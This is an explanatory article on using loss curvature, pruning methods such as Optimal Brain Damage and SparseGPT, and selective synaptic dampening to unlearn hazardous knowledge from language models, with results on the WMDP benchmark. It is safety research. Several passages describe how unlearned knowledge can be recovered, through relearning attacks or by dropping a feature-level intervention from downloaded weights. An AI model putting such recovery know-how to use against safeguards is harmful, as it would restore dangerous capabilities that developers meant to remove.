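# Using loss curvature to locate and remove hazardous memorized knowledge from neural networks

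## Loss curvature, memorization and unlearning

A neural network's loss is a number that measures how badly the network predicts some set of data. The curvature of the loss describes how fast this error grows as the network's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts, move away from their trained values. Some changes to the weights ruin predictions on almost every input, others ruin only a few, and a great many have no measurable effect. Curvature gives a way to tell these changes apart without trying each one.

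Engineers first used curvature to decide which weights they could delete to make a network smaller. Later researchers used it to trace a network's outputs back to its training data. More recently they have also applied it to a safety problem. Large language models train on huge amounts of internet text, and some of what they learn could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer system. Machine unlearning tries to remove such material from a trained model without retraining it. An unlearning method has to locate the unwanted material in the weights and change those weights without damaging the model's other abilities. Curvature might help with either task, but a method that does little damage to other abilities can easily appear to have located the material even when it hasn't.

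### The loss near a trained model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The loss L(θ) is the average over many tokens, where θ is the list of the model's n weights.

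The gradient, ∇L, is the list of n slopes of the loss, one per weight. Training moves the weights downhill until the slopes are small. The Hessian, H, is the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives, which measure how the slope along one weight changes when another weight moves.

Two weights are enough to show what this matrix measures. Suppose the loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = 50w₁² + 0.005w₂²

with its minimum where both weights are zero. Moving w₁ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5. Moving w₂ by the same 0.1 raises it by 0.00005, which is ten thousand times less. The Hessian has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the two curvatures differ by the same factor.

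Real networks are not this tidy, because their weights work in combination. Take instead

L(w₁, w₂) = 25(w₁ + w₂)² + 0.0025(w₁ − w₂)²

Here changing either weight alone by 0.1 increases the loss by about 0.25, so anyone who checked the weights one at a time would conclude that both are indispensable. But raising one by 0.1 while lowering the other by 0.1 increases the loss by only 0.0001. The surface is the same valley as before, turned by 45 degrees. The eigenvectors of the Hessian are the directions that run across and along the valley, and the eigenvalues, still 100 and 0.01, are the curvatures in those directions.

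For any number of weights, the second-order Taylor expansion gives the effect of a small change δ:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇Lᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Near the end of training, the slope term is small, so the last term accounts for most of the increase in loss. A step of length ε along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λε². A low-curvature direction is one in which this increase is close to zero.

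The expansion only holds for small steps, and deleting a large part of a weight matrix is a large step. Developers also rarely train a network all the way to a minimum, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) points out that the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues away from a minimum. Under the formula, the loss would then fall without limit as the weights move further along a corresponding eigenvector.

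### Stand-ins for the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with n weights has n² entries. For 7 billion weights, that is 4.9 × 10¹⁹ numbers, or close to 100 million terabytes at two bytes each, which is too much to store, let alone invert. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a better-behaved matrix, then approximate that matrix with much smaller pieces.

The swap starts from the chain rule. Write z for the raw scores that the network gives to the possible next tokens, J for the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the weights, and H_z for the curvature of the loss as a function of the scores. For each prediction, the Hessian splits into two parts:

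Jᵀ H_z J + Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ) · (Hessian of zₖ)

The Gauss-Newton Hessian keeps the first part, averaged over the data, and drops the second, which comes from the curvature of the network function itself and can have either sign. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains this tradeoff. The first part is never negative because the loss is convex in the scores. Curvature from different examples therefore cannot cancel, which also makes the matrix easier to estimate from a sample of the data.

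The Fisher information matrix arrives at the same place from statistics. For each input x, sample a token ŷ from the model's own predictions, take the gradient of its log-probability, and average the outer products:

F = average of ∇log p(ŷ | x) ∇log p(ŷ | x)ᵀ

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi et al., 2025) shows why this equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian for the usual language-model loss. A standard identity turns the average outer product into an average second derivative of −log p, which the chain rule splits into the two parts above. When the tokens come from the model's own distribution, the prediction errors ∂L/∂zₖ average to zero, and so does the second part. The remaining part depends on H_z, which depends only on the predicted probabilities and not on which token is sampled, so the two matrices are equal.

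The Fisher matrix also has a meaning that matters a good deal for unlearning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and for a small weight change

KL(outputs before ‖ outputs after) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

F measures how much the model's outputs change, whether they get better or worse, because the formula doesn't use correct answers. Someone who wants to preserve a model's behavior on ordinary text can use F to estimate how much any change to the weights would alter that behavior.

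The empirical Fisher, a variant that takes less compute, uses the true next tokens instead of sampled ones. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) argues that it isn't guaranteed to capture useful curvature. For example, when a regression model fits its data perfectly, every gradient on the true targets is zero, so the empirical Fisher is zero too, even though moving the weights would still make the fit much worse.

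### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The Fisher matrix is as large as the Hessian, so using it requires the second shortcut. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to speed up training. The form relevant here treats each weight matrix separately and ignores curvature that links different layers.

Take one weight matrix W. It receives an input vector a from the layer below and produces s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to s, again with a token sampled from the model. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product gaᵀ, so the gradient for the single weight Wᵢⱼ is gᵢaⱼ. The Fisher entry for a pair of weights Wᵢⱼ and Wₖₗ is therefore the average of gᵢaⱼgₖaₗ. K-FAC replaces the average of this product by a product of averages:

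average(gᵢgₖaⱼaₗ) ≈ average(gᵢgₖ) × average(aⱼaₗ)

Doing this for all pairs of weights at once gives

F ≈ G ⊗ A, with G = average of ggᵀ and A = average of aaᵀ

The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which puts a full copy of A, multiplied by the matching entry of G, in place of every entry of G. (Martens and Grosse write A ⊗ G. They stack the columns of W into a vector where most software stacks the rows, and nothing else differs.)

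For a weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs, the exact Fisher block has about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ entries, while A and G together have 137 million, roughly three times the number of weights.

The method assumes that products of inputs are statistically independent of products of output gradients. Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" and doubt that it becomes exact under any realistic conditions. They nevertheless found that it captured the coarse structure of the exact Fisher in a small network that classified handwritten digits. That result does not establish how well the approximation works for the rare, specialized content that unlearning targets in a large language model.

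Each eigenvector of G ⊗ A is built from a pair of smaller ones. If u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, then u ⊗ v is an eigenvector of G ⊗ A with eigenvalue λμ. As a change to W, it is the matrix uvᵀ, which shifts the output along u in proportion to the input's component along v. Its curvature is high when inputs often point along v and the loss is sensitive to outputs along u. There are as many pairs as weights in W, so W can be written entirely in terms of them. The curvature basis is this set of pairs, ordered from high to low curvature.

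A small made-up example shows how the independence assumption can fail. Let W be a 2×2 matrix. On 60% of inputs, a = (1, 0) and g = ±(1, 0). On the other 40%, a = (0, 1) and g = ±(0, 1). Each input feature matters for only one output.

| Weight | True curvature | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| W₁₁ | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| W₁₂ | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| W₂₁ | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| W₂₂ | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

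K-FAC measures how often each input feature and each output gradient occurs, but not which ones occur together. It therefore assigns curvature to two weights that do nothing, and ranks W₂₂, which serves 40% of the inputs, lowest. An edit that deleted the lowest-curvature weight would remove W₂₂ instead of one of the two unused weights.

EK-FAC repairs this kind of error. George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, keep the eigenvectors that K-FAC finds but stop assuming that each eigenvalue is a product λμ. They measure it directly, as the average squared gradient along each pair:

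curvature of the pair (u, v) = average of (uᵀg · aᵀv)²

George and colleagues prove that, for that set of eigenvectors, these values give the smallest total squared error across the entries of the matrix, so EK-FAC never fits worse than K-FAC by this measure. EK-FAC still uses K-FAC's approximate eigenvectors. George and colleagues also warn that a closer fit to the matrix does not guarantee a better result after inverting it. Several methods need the inverse because they divide a gradient by the curvature to find a change to the weights that raises the loss only a little. Many eigenvalues are close to zero, so those methods first add a small constant to all of them, which is called damping.

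EK-FAC needs a second pass over the data and stores one more number per weight. Both approximations work at scale, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports using EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Curvature depends on the data

Every matrix above is an average over some dataset, so a model's curvature is always measured on particular data, such as Wikipedia articles, virology papers, or a single paragraph. The same weight change may leave the loss on Wikipedia articles unchanged while sharply increasing it on virology papers.

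This dependence explains why studies seem to disagree about whether memorization is associated with sharp or flat directions. Studies of single examples find that the loss on a memorized example is sharply curved, because a small change to the relevant weights disrupts the recitation. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya, et al., 2025) averages curvature over about 20 million tokens and associates memorization with the flattest directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1,000 on a single example and zero on 999,999 others, while a second has a curvature of 1 on all million. Their averages are 0.001 and 1, so the first direction looks flat by comparison. Merullo and colleagues write that such idiosyncratic directions "largely cancel" in the average, but "are diluted" would be more accurate, because the Fisher contributions are never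 negative and so can't cancel.

Low curvature along a direction, measured on a broad dataset, indicates that few of the examples depend on that direction, but not what those examples are about. Directions used to recall a recipe for a nerve agent, a rare medical diagnosis or the capital of a small country might all have similarly low curvature, and so might a direction that the model never uses.

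Other methods choose their data differently. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a forget set, the data whose effect should be removed, and a retain set, the data on which behaviour should stay the same. It computes curvature on the retain set alone, to protect ordinary behaviour, and takes the direction of the edit from the gradient on the forget set.

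### What a model might have to forget

Verbatim memorization is the easiest target to define. A model has memorized a passage in this sense if it can complete the passage word for word from its opening. Merullo and colleagues test this by giving a model 64 tokens from its training data and checking whether its most probable continuation reproduces the next 48. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, reports that the model Llama 3.1 70B can produce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book when given only its opening words.

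Knowledge of a fact is less tied to any one text. A model that knows that Paris is the capital of France can say so in many phrasings and languages and use the fact in an argument. The model still has to store the city's name, because reasoning alone can't produce it. But a test for word-for-word recitation could miss this knowledge completely.

Hazardous knowledge means facts and methods that would help someone cause mass harm. This definition is based on consequences, so a network may not store hazardous knowledge differently from other knowledge. Some of it may be a memorized protocol, but much of it may be ordinary biology or programming, spread over thousands of documents and dangerous only when combined. A model that can no longer recite a protocol might still explain each step in its own words.

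Some evidence suggests that model behaviour in general is spread out in this way. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* estimates which training sequences most affected particular outputs, and finds the influence spread over many sequences rather than concentrated in a few. The search covered only part of the training data and did not single out hazardous topics, so the result supports the worry but is not conclusive.

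In the ToFU benchmark, researchers train a model on facts about fictitious authors, then use an unlearning method to remove them. Because the researchers know exactly which data contained those facts, they can use it as the forget set and train a second model without it for comparison. McKinney and colleagues note that when a model has learned a capability from the open internet, developers often cannot identify which texts were responsible. They then use a stand-in forget set, such as a collection of virology papers, and measure success by proxy too, usually with the multiple-choice questions of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP).

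### Suppression, removal and three tests

A model that stops giving dangerous answers may still be able to give them. Suppression only stops a model from producing content, whereas removal leaves nothing in the weights from which anyone could easily recover it. For instance, an edit might scramble the model's response whenever a question mentions viruses but leave the underlying knowledge intact. The result would look just like removal on a multiple-choice test.

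Suppression is enough for some purposes. It may be all a company needs if it keeps its weights private and wants its chatbot to recite fewer copyrighted passages. Suppression is less secure when anyone can download the weights, or when customers can pay to train the model further, because an attacker can then try a relearning attack, which means training the edited model a little more to see whether the old content comes back. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to remove memories fully and expect that memorized text may resurface after more training. McKinney and colleagues describe further training as a common and effective attack on unlearned models.

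The following sections therefore apply the same three tests to each method. The first is whether the method finds the target. A lower score on the forget set is weak evidence by itself, because damage almost anywhere in the model would lower it. Better evidence comes from testing the model on similar content that the method did not use, and from comparing the edit with others of similar size that don't use curvature.

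The second test measures collateral loss, the damage to knowledge and skills that the edit was not meant to touch. General exams and average loss on ordinary text catch broad damage, but they are much worse at catching the loss of a rare skill, because a few ruined answers barely change an average over thousands. Average curvature hides a rare dependence for the same reason.

The third question is whether the target knowledge returns, which can be measured by how much data and training the edited model needs to relearn it. Almost any model can learn virology from enough virology textbooks, so relearning alone is weak evidence that the knowledge remained. The edited model should be compared with a similar model that never had the knowledge. If the edited model needs far less data and training, much of the content was still in its weights.

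## Pruning weights by curvature: from Optimal Brain Damage to selective dampening

Pruning a network means setting some of its trained weights to zero. In the late 1980s, engineers did this because a smaller network runs faster and, when training data are scarce, often makes fewer mistakes on new examples. They wanted to delete the weights that mattered least. Unlearning instead targets the weights that matter to one kind of content and to little else, but researchers still choose them using a version of the estimate that the early pruning work introduced.

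### Optimal Brain Damage

The direct way to learn what a weight contributes is to set it to zero, measure the loss again, and repeat this for every weight in the network. That is far too slow. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated the answer from the Taylor expansion instead. They assume that training has reached a minimum, so the slope term disappears, and that the loss is close to quadratic, so nothing beyond the second-order term matters. They also drop every entry of the Hessian off the diagonal. The cost of deleting several weights is then just the sum of the costs of deleting each one alone:

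increase in loss ≈ ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ²

Deleting weight i changes it by δᵢ = −wᵢ. Its saliency, the estimated rise in loss, is therefore

sᵢ = ½ hᵢᵢwᵢ²

A weight's saliency depends on its size as well as its curvature. A weight of 2 with curvature 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2. A weight of 0.1 with curvature 10 has a saliency of only 0.05, so Optimal Brain Damage deletes it first. Its curvature is a hundred times higher, but the weight is so close to zero that deleting it raises the loss less. If its curvature were 100, its saliency would be 0.5 and Optimal Brain Damage would delete the larger weight first, whereas a method that deletes the smallest weights would still start with the smaller one.

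Computing the diagonal of the Hessian takes about as much work as computing the gradient. The procedure is to train the network, compute the saliencies, delete some of the weights with the lowest saliencies, retrain, and repeat.

"Optimal Brain Damage" tested saliency-based pruning on a network that read handwritten and printed digits, with 2,578 free weights and about 9,300 training examples. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The sum of the saliencies predicted the actual error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights. After that the prediction fell short, partly because the ignored off-diagonal terms had begun to add up. With retraining, deleting about 1,500 weights, or 60%, left the error on both training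 and test data almost unchanged.

That recovery is the purpose of retraining when the goal is a smaller network, but it also suggests that a relearning attack, which works the same way, could restore unlearned knowledge.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian and let the remaining weights change. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, finds the change δ that sets weight q to zero with the smallest increase in loss, by minimizing ½δᵀHδ subject to δ_q = −w_q.

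With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, the solution has to satisfy Hδ = −μe_q, where e_q is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. So δ = −μH⁻¹e_q, and the constraint fixes μ at w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq. Substituting back gives the change to all the weights and its cost:

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

saliency of q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

If H happens to be diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq, the saliency is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage, and no other weight moves.

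The tilted valley from the previous section shows how much the difference can matter. Shift its minimum so that both weights equal 1:

L = 25(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + 0.0025(w₁ − w₂)²

Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are about 50, so Optimal Brain Damage estimates that deleting w₁ will raise the loss by 25. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes w₁ and raises w₂ from 1 to almost 2, which keeps the sum nearly constant, so the loss rises by only 0.01. The diagonal estimate is also wrong for deleting both weights, since it predicts an increase of 50 and the actual increase is 100. If the minimum were instead at 1 and −1, the prediction would still be 50, but the loss would rise by only 0.01 because deleting both weights would leave their sum unchanged.

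Hassibi and Stork approximated the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Since this is an average of outer products, they could build up its inverse one training example at a time. Storage still grows with the square of the number of weights, so their networks had thousands of weights at most.

The smallest network had nine weights and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Hassibi and Stork trained it from several starting points and then deleted one weight by each method. Optimal Brain Surgeon always chose a weight that the network could spare, while Optimal Brain Damage and deletion by size did so only sometimes. In the case they illustrate, the networks pruned by the other two methods could not solve XOR even after retraining. On the MONK's problems, three small benchmarks based on logical rules, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14,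 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. Hassibi and Stork also pruned a version of NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, from 5,546 weights to 1,560 with some retraining along the way, and its test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701.

Hassibi and Stork report that the Hessian was far from diagonal in every problem they examined. In a follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993) add that the retraining Optimal Brain Damage requires may make a network worse on new data. They suggest that retraining puts noise back into the system, which would mean that some of what pruning removed comes back.

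### Pruning models with billions of weights

The full Hessian of a modern network is too large to invert. WoodFisher (Sidak Pal Singh and Dan Alistarh, 2020) extended the example-by-example inversion to networks with millions of weights by using the empirical Fisher and keeping only blocks along its diagonal. SparseGPT (Elias Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) made a further simplification to handle language models with billions of weights. It prunes one layer at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's outputs close to the original ones on a small sample of text (Jin, Clement and colleagues, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, 2023).

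When the goal is to preserve a layer's output, every row of the weight matrix has the same curvature, so one inverse works for all the rows. Up to a constant, this curvature is the matrix A from K-FAC, the average outer product of the layer's inputs. However, the calculation no longer includes the model's own loss. SparseGPT estimates how much a deletion changes a layer's output, whether or not that output matters for predicting the next token.

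SparseGPT works well as measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss and the usual standard. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) reports a perplexity of 7.22 for LLaMA-7B after SparseGPT deletes half of its weights, compared with 17.29 after deleting the half with the smallest magnitudes. The same paper introduces Wanda, which scores each weight by its magnitude times the typical magnitude of its input and does not adjust the remaining weights after pruning. This score is the square root of the Optimal Brain Damage saliency for the layer's output, and pruning with it gives a perplexity of 7.26. At this level of pruning, a diagonal estimate of the curvature therefore does about as well as the full inverse Hessian, at least on average text.

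### What pruned networks lose first

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) measured how pruning affects accuracy on individual classes. They trained 30 image classifiers at each of several pruning levels, and 30 without pruning, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Deleting 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%. But 637 of the classes gained or lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy relative to the overall change, and the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

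For about 10% of the test images, the pruned networks as a group gave a different label from the unpruned ones. These images were already hard for an unpruned network, which labeled 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also found that 44% of the affected images required telling apart closely similar classes, compared with 9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning mainly harms a network's performance on rare and atypical cases.

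They deleted weights by size and tested on images outside the training set, so they did not measure memorization directly. Memorized content should still behave similarly, because few examples depend on the weights that store it, and those weights therefore have low saliency on broad data.

Jin and colleagues found a related pattern in language models when they pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT, allowing a 5% relative drop in accuracy. On questions that the model had to answer from memory, accuracy reached that limit when about 30 to 40% of the weights were removed. The models could lose 50 to 60% when the prompt contained the answer, and 70% when it contained a made-up answer that the model had to use in place of the one it remembered. Jin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared unpruned models of different sizes, so the pruning results don't show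 that curvature had located the facts. Having fewer weights seems to hurt recall before it hurts the use of information in the prompt, whether the model was pruned or was smaller to begin with.

*Pruning as a Defense* (2025) finds that the more heavily language models are pruned, the less of their training data they reproduce verbatim. Pruning across the whole network reduces this memorization most, but it also raises perplexity more than pruning layer by layer does.

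Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. They chose which heads to remove by learning an on-off switch for each one, not by measuring curvature. Training penalized every head left on and any rise in the loss on Wikipedia articles. This removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL. The model could then complete only 473 of 5,540 memorized passages, and its perplexity on other Wikipedia articles improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

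In Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's control experiment, removing 729 heads at random left even fewer passages, 330, but raised perplexity to 147. They also found that choosing heads with a different benchmark gave a different set, and removing those heads still suppressed recitation. They infer that memorization is spread across the attention heads. If so, almost any large deletion would have disrupted recitation, and choosing the heads well mostly protected the rest of the model.

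### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Curvature averaged over broad data doesn't distinguish dangerous rare content from harmless rare content. Computing each weight's importance separately on the content to forget and on everything else might. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) bases an unlearning method on this comparison.

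They begin with the crudest version, which deletes every weight that has any importance for the forget set. That would wreck the network, since nearly all weights have some. Their method, usually shortened to SSD, therefore works as follows:

1. For each weight i, compute the average squared gradient of the loss over the whole training set. Call this Dᵢ and store it.
2. Compute the same average over the forget set. Call this Fᵢ.
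3. Select the weight if Fᵢ > αDᵢ, where α is a threshold.
4. Multiply each selected weight by λDᵢ/Fᵢ, or by 1 if that is smaller. The constant λ controls how gentle the edit is.

Foster et al. compare the forget set with the whole training set rather than the retain set alone, so that they can compute Dᵢ once and reuse it for every later request. The two comparison sets are almost the same when the forget set is small. Their method has no repair or retraining step.

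With α = 10 and λ = 1, the values used in most of the SSD experiments, a weight that is 25 times as important to the forget set as to the training data shrinks to 4% of its size. A weight with a ratio of 11 shrinks to 9%, and one with a ratio of 9 is unchanged. Every selected weight loses more than 90% of its value at these settings, so dampening is in practice close to deletion, although it is meant to be more gradual. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still uses the same values when it applies SSD to a single training record.

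The rule uses curvature but can omit weight sizes, which Optimal Brain Damage includes, because a weight's saliency contains the same factor ½wᵢ² on both datasets and this cancels in the ratio. However, the ratio measures only relative importance, so a weight that hardly affects either dataset can still pass the threshold, and shrinking it has little effect.

A more serious problem is that the squared gradients use the true labels. As *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) notes, this makes them the diagonal of the empirical Fisher, which shrinks faster than the true Fisher as predictions become more accurate. If a model choosing between two tokens gives the right one a probability of 0.99, the squared gradient with respect to the model's score is 0.0001, while the true Fisher value is 0.0099. The better a model has memorized a passage, the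 less important the weights that store it will appear. *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024) replaces the gradient of the loss with the gradient of the size of the model's output. This variant should avoid the problem because it needs no labels, but it was tested only on image models.

The original SSD experiments also used image classifiers. The table gives results for one of them, ResNet18, in percent. Foster and colleagues trained the "Retrained" network from scratch without the forget set, and a successful edit should match its behaviour. A membership inference attack uses a network's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training data, and the table shows how often it classifies the forgotten images as training data.

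| Forget set | Measure | Original | Retrained | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rocket" class | Accuracy on forget set | 80.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Accuracy on the rest | 76.3 | 72.8 | 74.5 |
| | Membership attack | 93.4 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| "Sea" images, part of a larger class | Accuracy on forget set | 96.3 | 91.5 | 75.4 |
| | Accuracy on the rest | 82.4 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| | Membership attack | 90.8 | 52.1 | 21.8 |
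| 100 random images | Accuracy on forget set | 95.3 | 94.1 | 93.6 |
| | Accuracy on the rest | 90.7 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| | Membership attack | 75.8 | 74.2 | 72.7 |

To remove the rocket class, SSD changed only 1.7% of the weights and took two minutes, compared with 30 minutes for retraining. An earlier Fisher-based method, which adds noise to all the weights, took eight hours and left the network with 1% accuracy on the other classes. But a whole class is easy to remove, because the last layer of a classifier has its own set of weights for each class, and disabling those is enough to bring accuracy on that class to zero.

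The other two cases are closer to the problem of hazardous knowledge, and less encouraging. A network trained without the sea images still classifies most of them correctly, because it has learned from similar scenes. SSD pushed accuracy well below that level, so it damaged knowledge that the network had learned from the remaining data. With random images, the original and retrained networks behave so similarly that the test can hardly show whether SSD removed anything. Foster and colleagues did not test whether further training brings back the forgotten knowledge.

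### Selective pruning of language models

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, applied the same comparison to language models but left curvature out of it. They considered Hessian-based pruning too expensive at this scale. Instead, they measure how strongly each neuron responds, on average, to the forget data and to the retain data, and score it by

score = average absolute activation on forget data / (average absolute activation on retain data + ε)

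where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recompute the scores on the damaged model, and repeat.

Their main test was to remove the ability to write computer code while keeping performance on the Pile, a large collection of general text. In OPT-6.7B, a model with 6.7 billion weights, they reduced accuracy at predicting the next token of code by about 35%, while accuracy on general text fell by 5%. When they reduced code accuracy by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. They could also keep code while damaging general text. This is good evidence that the scores find something specific, because a method that merely weakened the whole model would not work in both directions.

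The method works better when the two datasets differ more. Pochinkov and Schoots had more trouble separating Python from other programming languages than code from general text. Removing dangerous virology from a model that should still know ordinary virology looks more like separating Python from other languages. Results also vary between models. The largest gap between the damage to code and the damage to general text was 60 percentage points in OPT-1.3B but 46 in Pythia-1.4B, perhaps because OPT was trained with neurons randomly switched off, which may make them more specialized.

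Pochinkov and Schoots also repeated the rocket experiment on a larger image model, where their method and SSD both reduced accuracy on rockets to zero and kept 89% accuracy on the rest. In that test, squared gradients had no clear advantage over simple activation averages. Pochinkov and Schoots hoped that deleting neurons would remove abilities rather than just hide them, but they did not test relearning because it would have taken too many resources.

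### Tests on hazardous knowledge

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested SSD on hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B, a chat model with 7 billion weights, and it did badly. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 55.2% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 34.0% on the cybersecurity questions, but it also fell from 58.5% to 41.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Guessing would score 25% on each test. Relative to that baseline, the model lost about half of its general knowledge and only a quarter of its hazardous biology knowledge. Li and colleagues' own fine-tuning method, which disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text, lowered biology accuracy to 29.3% and left MMLU at 57.0%.

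A gentler edit avoids the damage but removes almost nothing. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on Gemma-2-2B, using 522 biology questions that the model answered correctly in every order of the four options, so the starting score was 100%. It compared each method's lowest score among settings that kept at least 99% of the model's accuracy on MMLU. SSD's lowest score was 99.4%, meaning the model forgot three questions. Questions that a model answers so reliably may be especially hard to remove, and gradient ascent, which just raises the loss on the forget set, also scored 99.4%. However, the activation-based fine-tuning method RMU reached 50% under the same rules.

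*RapidUn* (2025) adds a result in the same direction. It compares ways to make Llama-3-8B unlearn its response to an attacker's triggers. The attack still worked 83% of the time after unlearning with a baseline labelled "Fisher Unlearn", against 25% after gradient ascent, with the same perplexity on clean text. This is weak evidence about SSD in particular, because researchers have used the name Fisher for several different algorithms.

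### When knowledge is spread over many weights

One likely reason for these failures is that SSD scores each weight separately. Suppose a model's predictions on ordinary text depend on w₁ + w₂ and its predictions on hazardous text depend on w₁ − w₂, with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. Each weight is equally important for both kinds of text, so the ratio of its two importance scores is 1. With a threshold of 10, SSD changes nothing, and deleting either weight by hand would damage both abilities. Setting both weights to 2 would remove the hazardous part without changing predictions on ordinary text, because the difference would fall to 0 while the sum stayed at 4.

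The full curvature matrices contain the information needed to find this edit, because the entry that links the two weights is positive for ordinary text and negative for hazardous text. A diagonal approximation discards that entry. In a large model, knowledge about a pathogen may depend on small contributions from millions of weights that are also used for other things. No single weight would then stand out by a factor of ten, even if some combination of them did. K-FAC can represent such combinations within a weight matrix.

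Alternatively, dangerous and ordinary biology may rely on the same computations, in which case no combination would separate them and a better approximation to the curvature would not help. The tests of SSD on WMDP fit either explanation.

Muhamed and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of components matters. Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compare each feature's average squared activation on biology papers with that on Wikipedia text, and select the features with a high ratio of the first to the second. When enough of a prompt's words activate the selected features, the method sets these features to a large negative value. Accuracy on the biology questions fell to 29.6%, while the model kept 99.3% of its accuracy on MMLU. So a comparison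 much like SSD's worked far better on features than on individual weights.

Some of that improvement comes from intervening only on suspicious prompts, since applying the same change to all prompts lowered MMLU scores. The selection rule also helped: with the intervention applied to every prompt, choosing features by squared activation instead of by how often they were active gave biology scores that were 8% lower on average, with a similar loss of general knowledge. Muhamed and colleagues derive their rule from the Fisher information, though only under a simplified model in which a feature has the same effect in every context. The method doesn't edit the language model's weights, so anyone who has a copy of them can leave out the intervention and recover the hazardous knowledge without retraining.

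## Influence functions and one-step removal of training data

Influence functions start from the training data, unlike pruning methods, which start from the weights and choose which ones to delete. An influence function estimates how a model's weights would have turned out if one training example had been missing, without retraining the model. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s to check how heavily a fitted model depends on single data points, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

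The calculation gives a change to the weights that approximately removes the example's effect, so it can be used for unlearning. It also ranks training examples by their effect on a chosen output, and this ranking might show which documents gave a model a dangerous ability.

### The effect of dropping one example

Let the training loss be the average over n examples, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ), and let θ̂ be the weights that minimize it. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes R(θ) + εℓ(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, and at the new minimum the slope is again zero:

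∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

A first-order Taylor expansion around θ̂ turns this into

∇R(θ̂) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ̂) + [H + ε∇²ℓ(z, θ̂)]Δ ≈ 0

The first term is zero because θ̂ was a minimum. The product of ε∇²ℓ and Δ multiplies two small quantities, so the standard derivation drops it. What remains is

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

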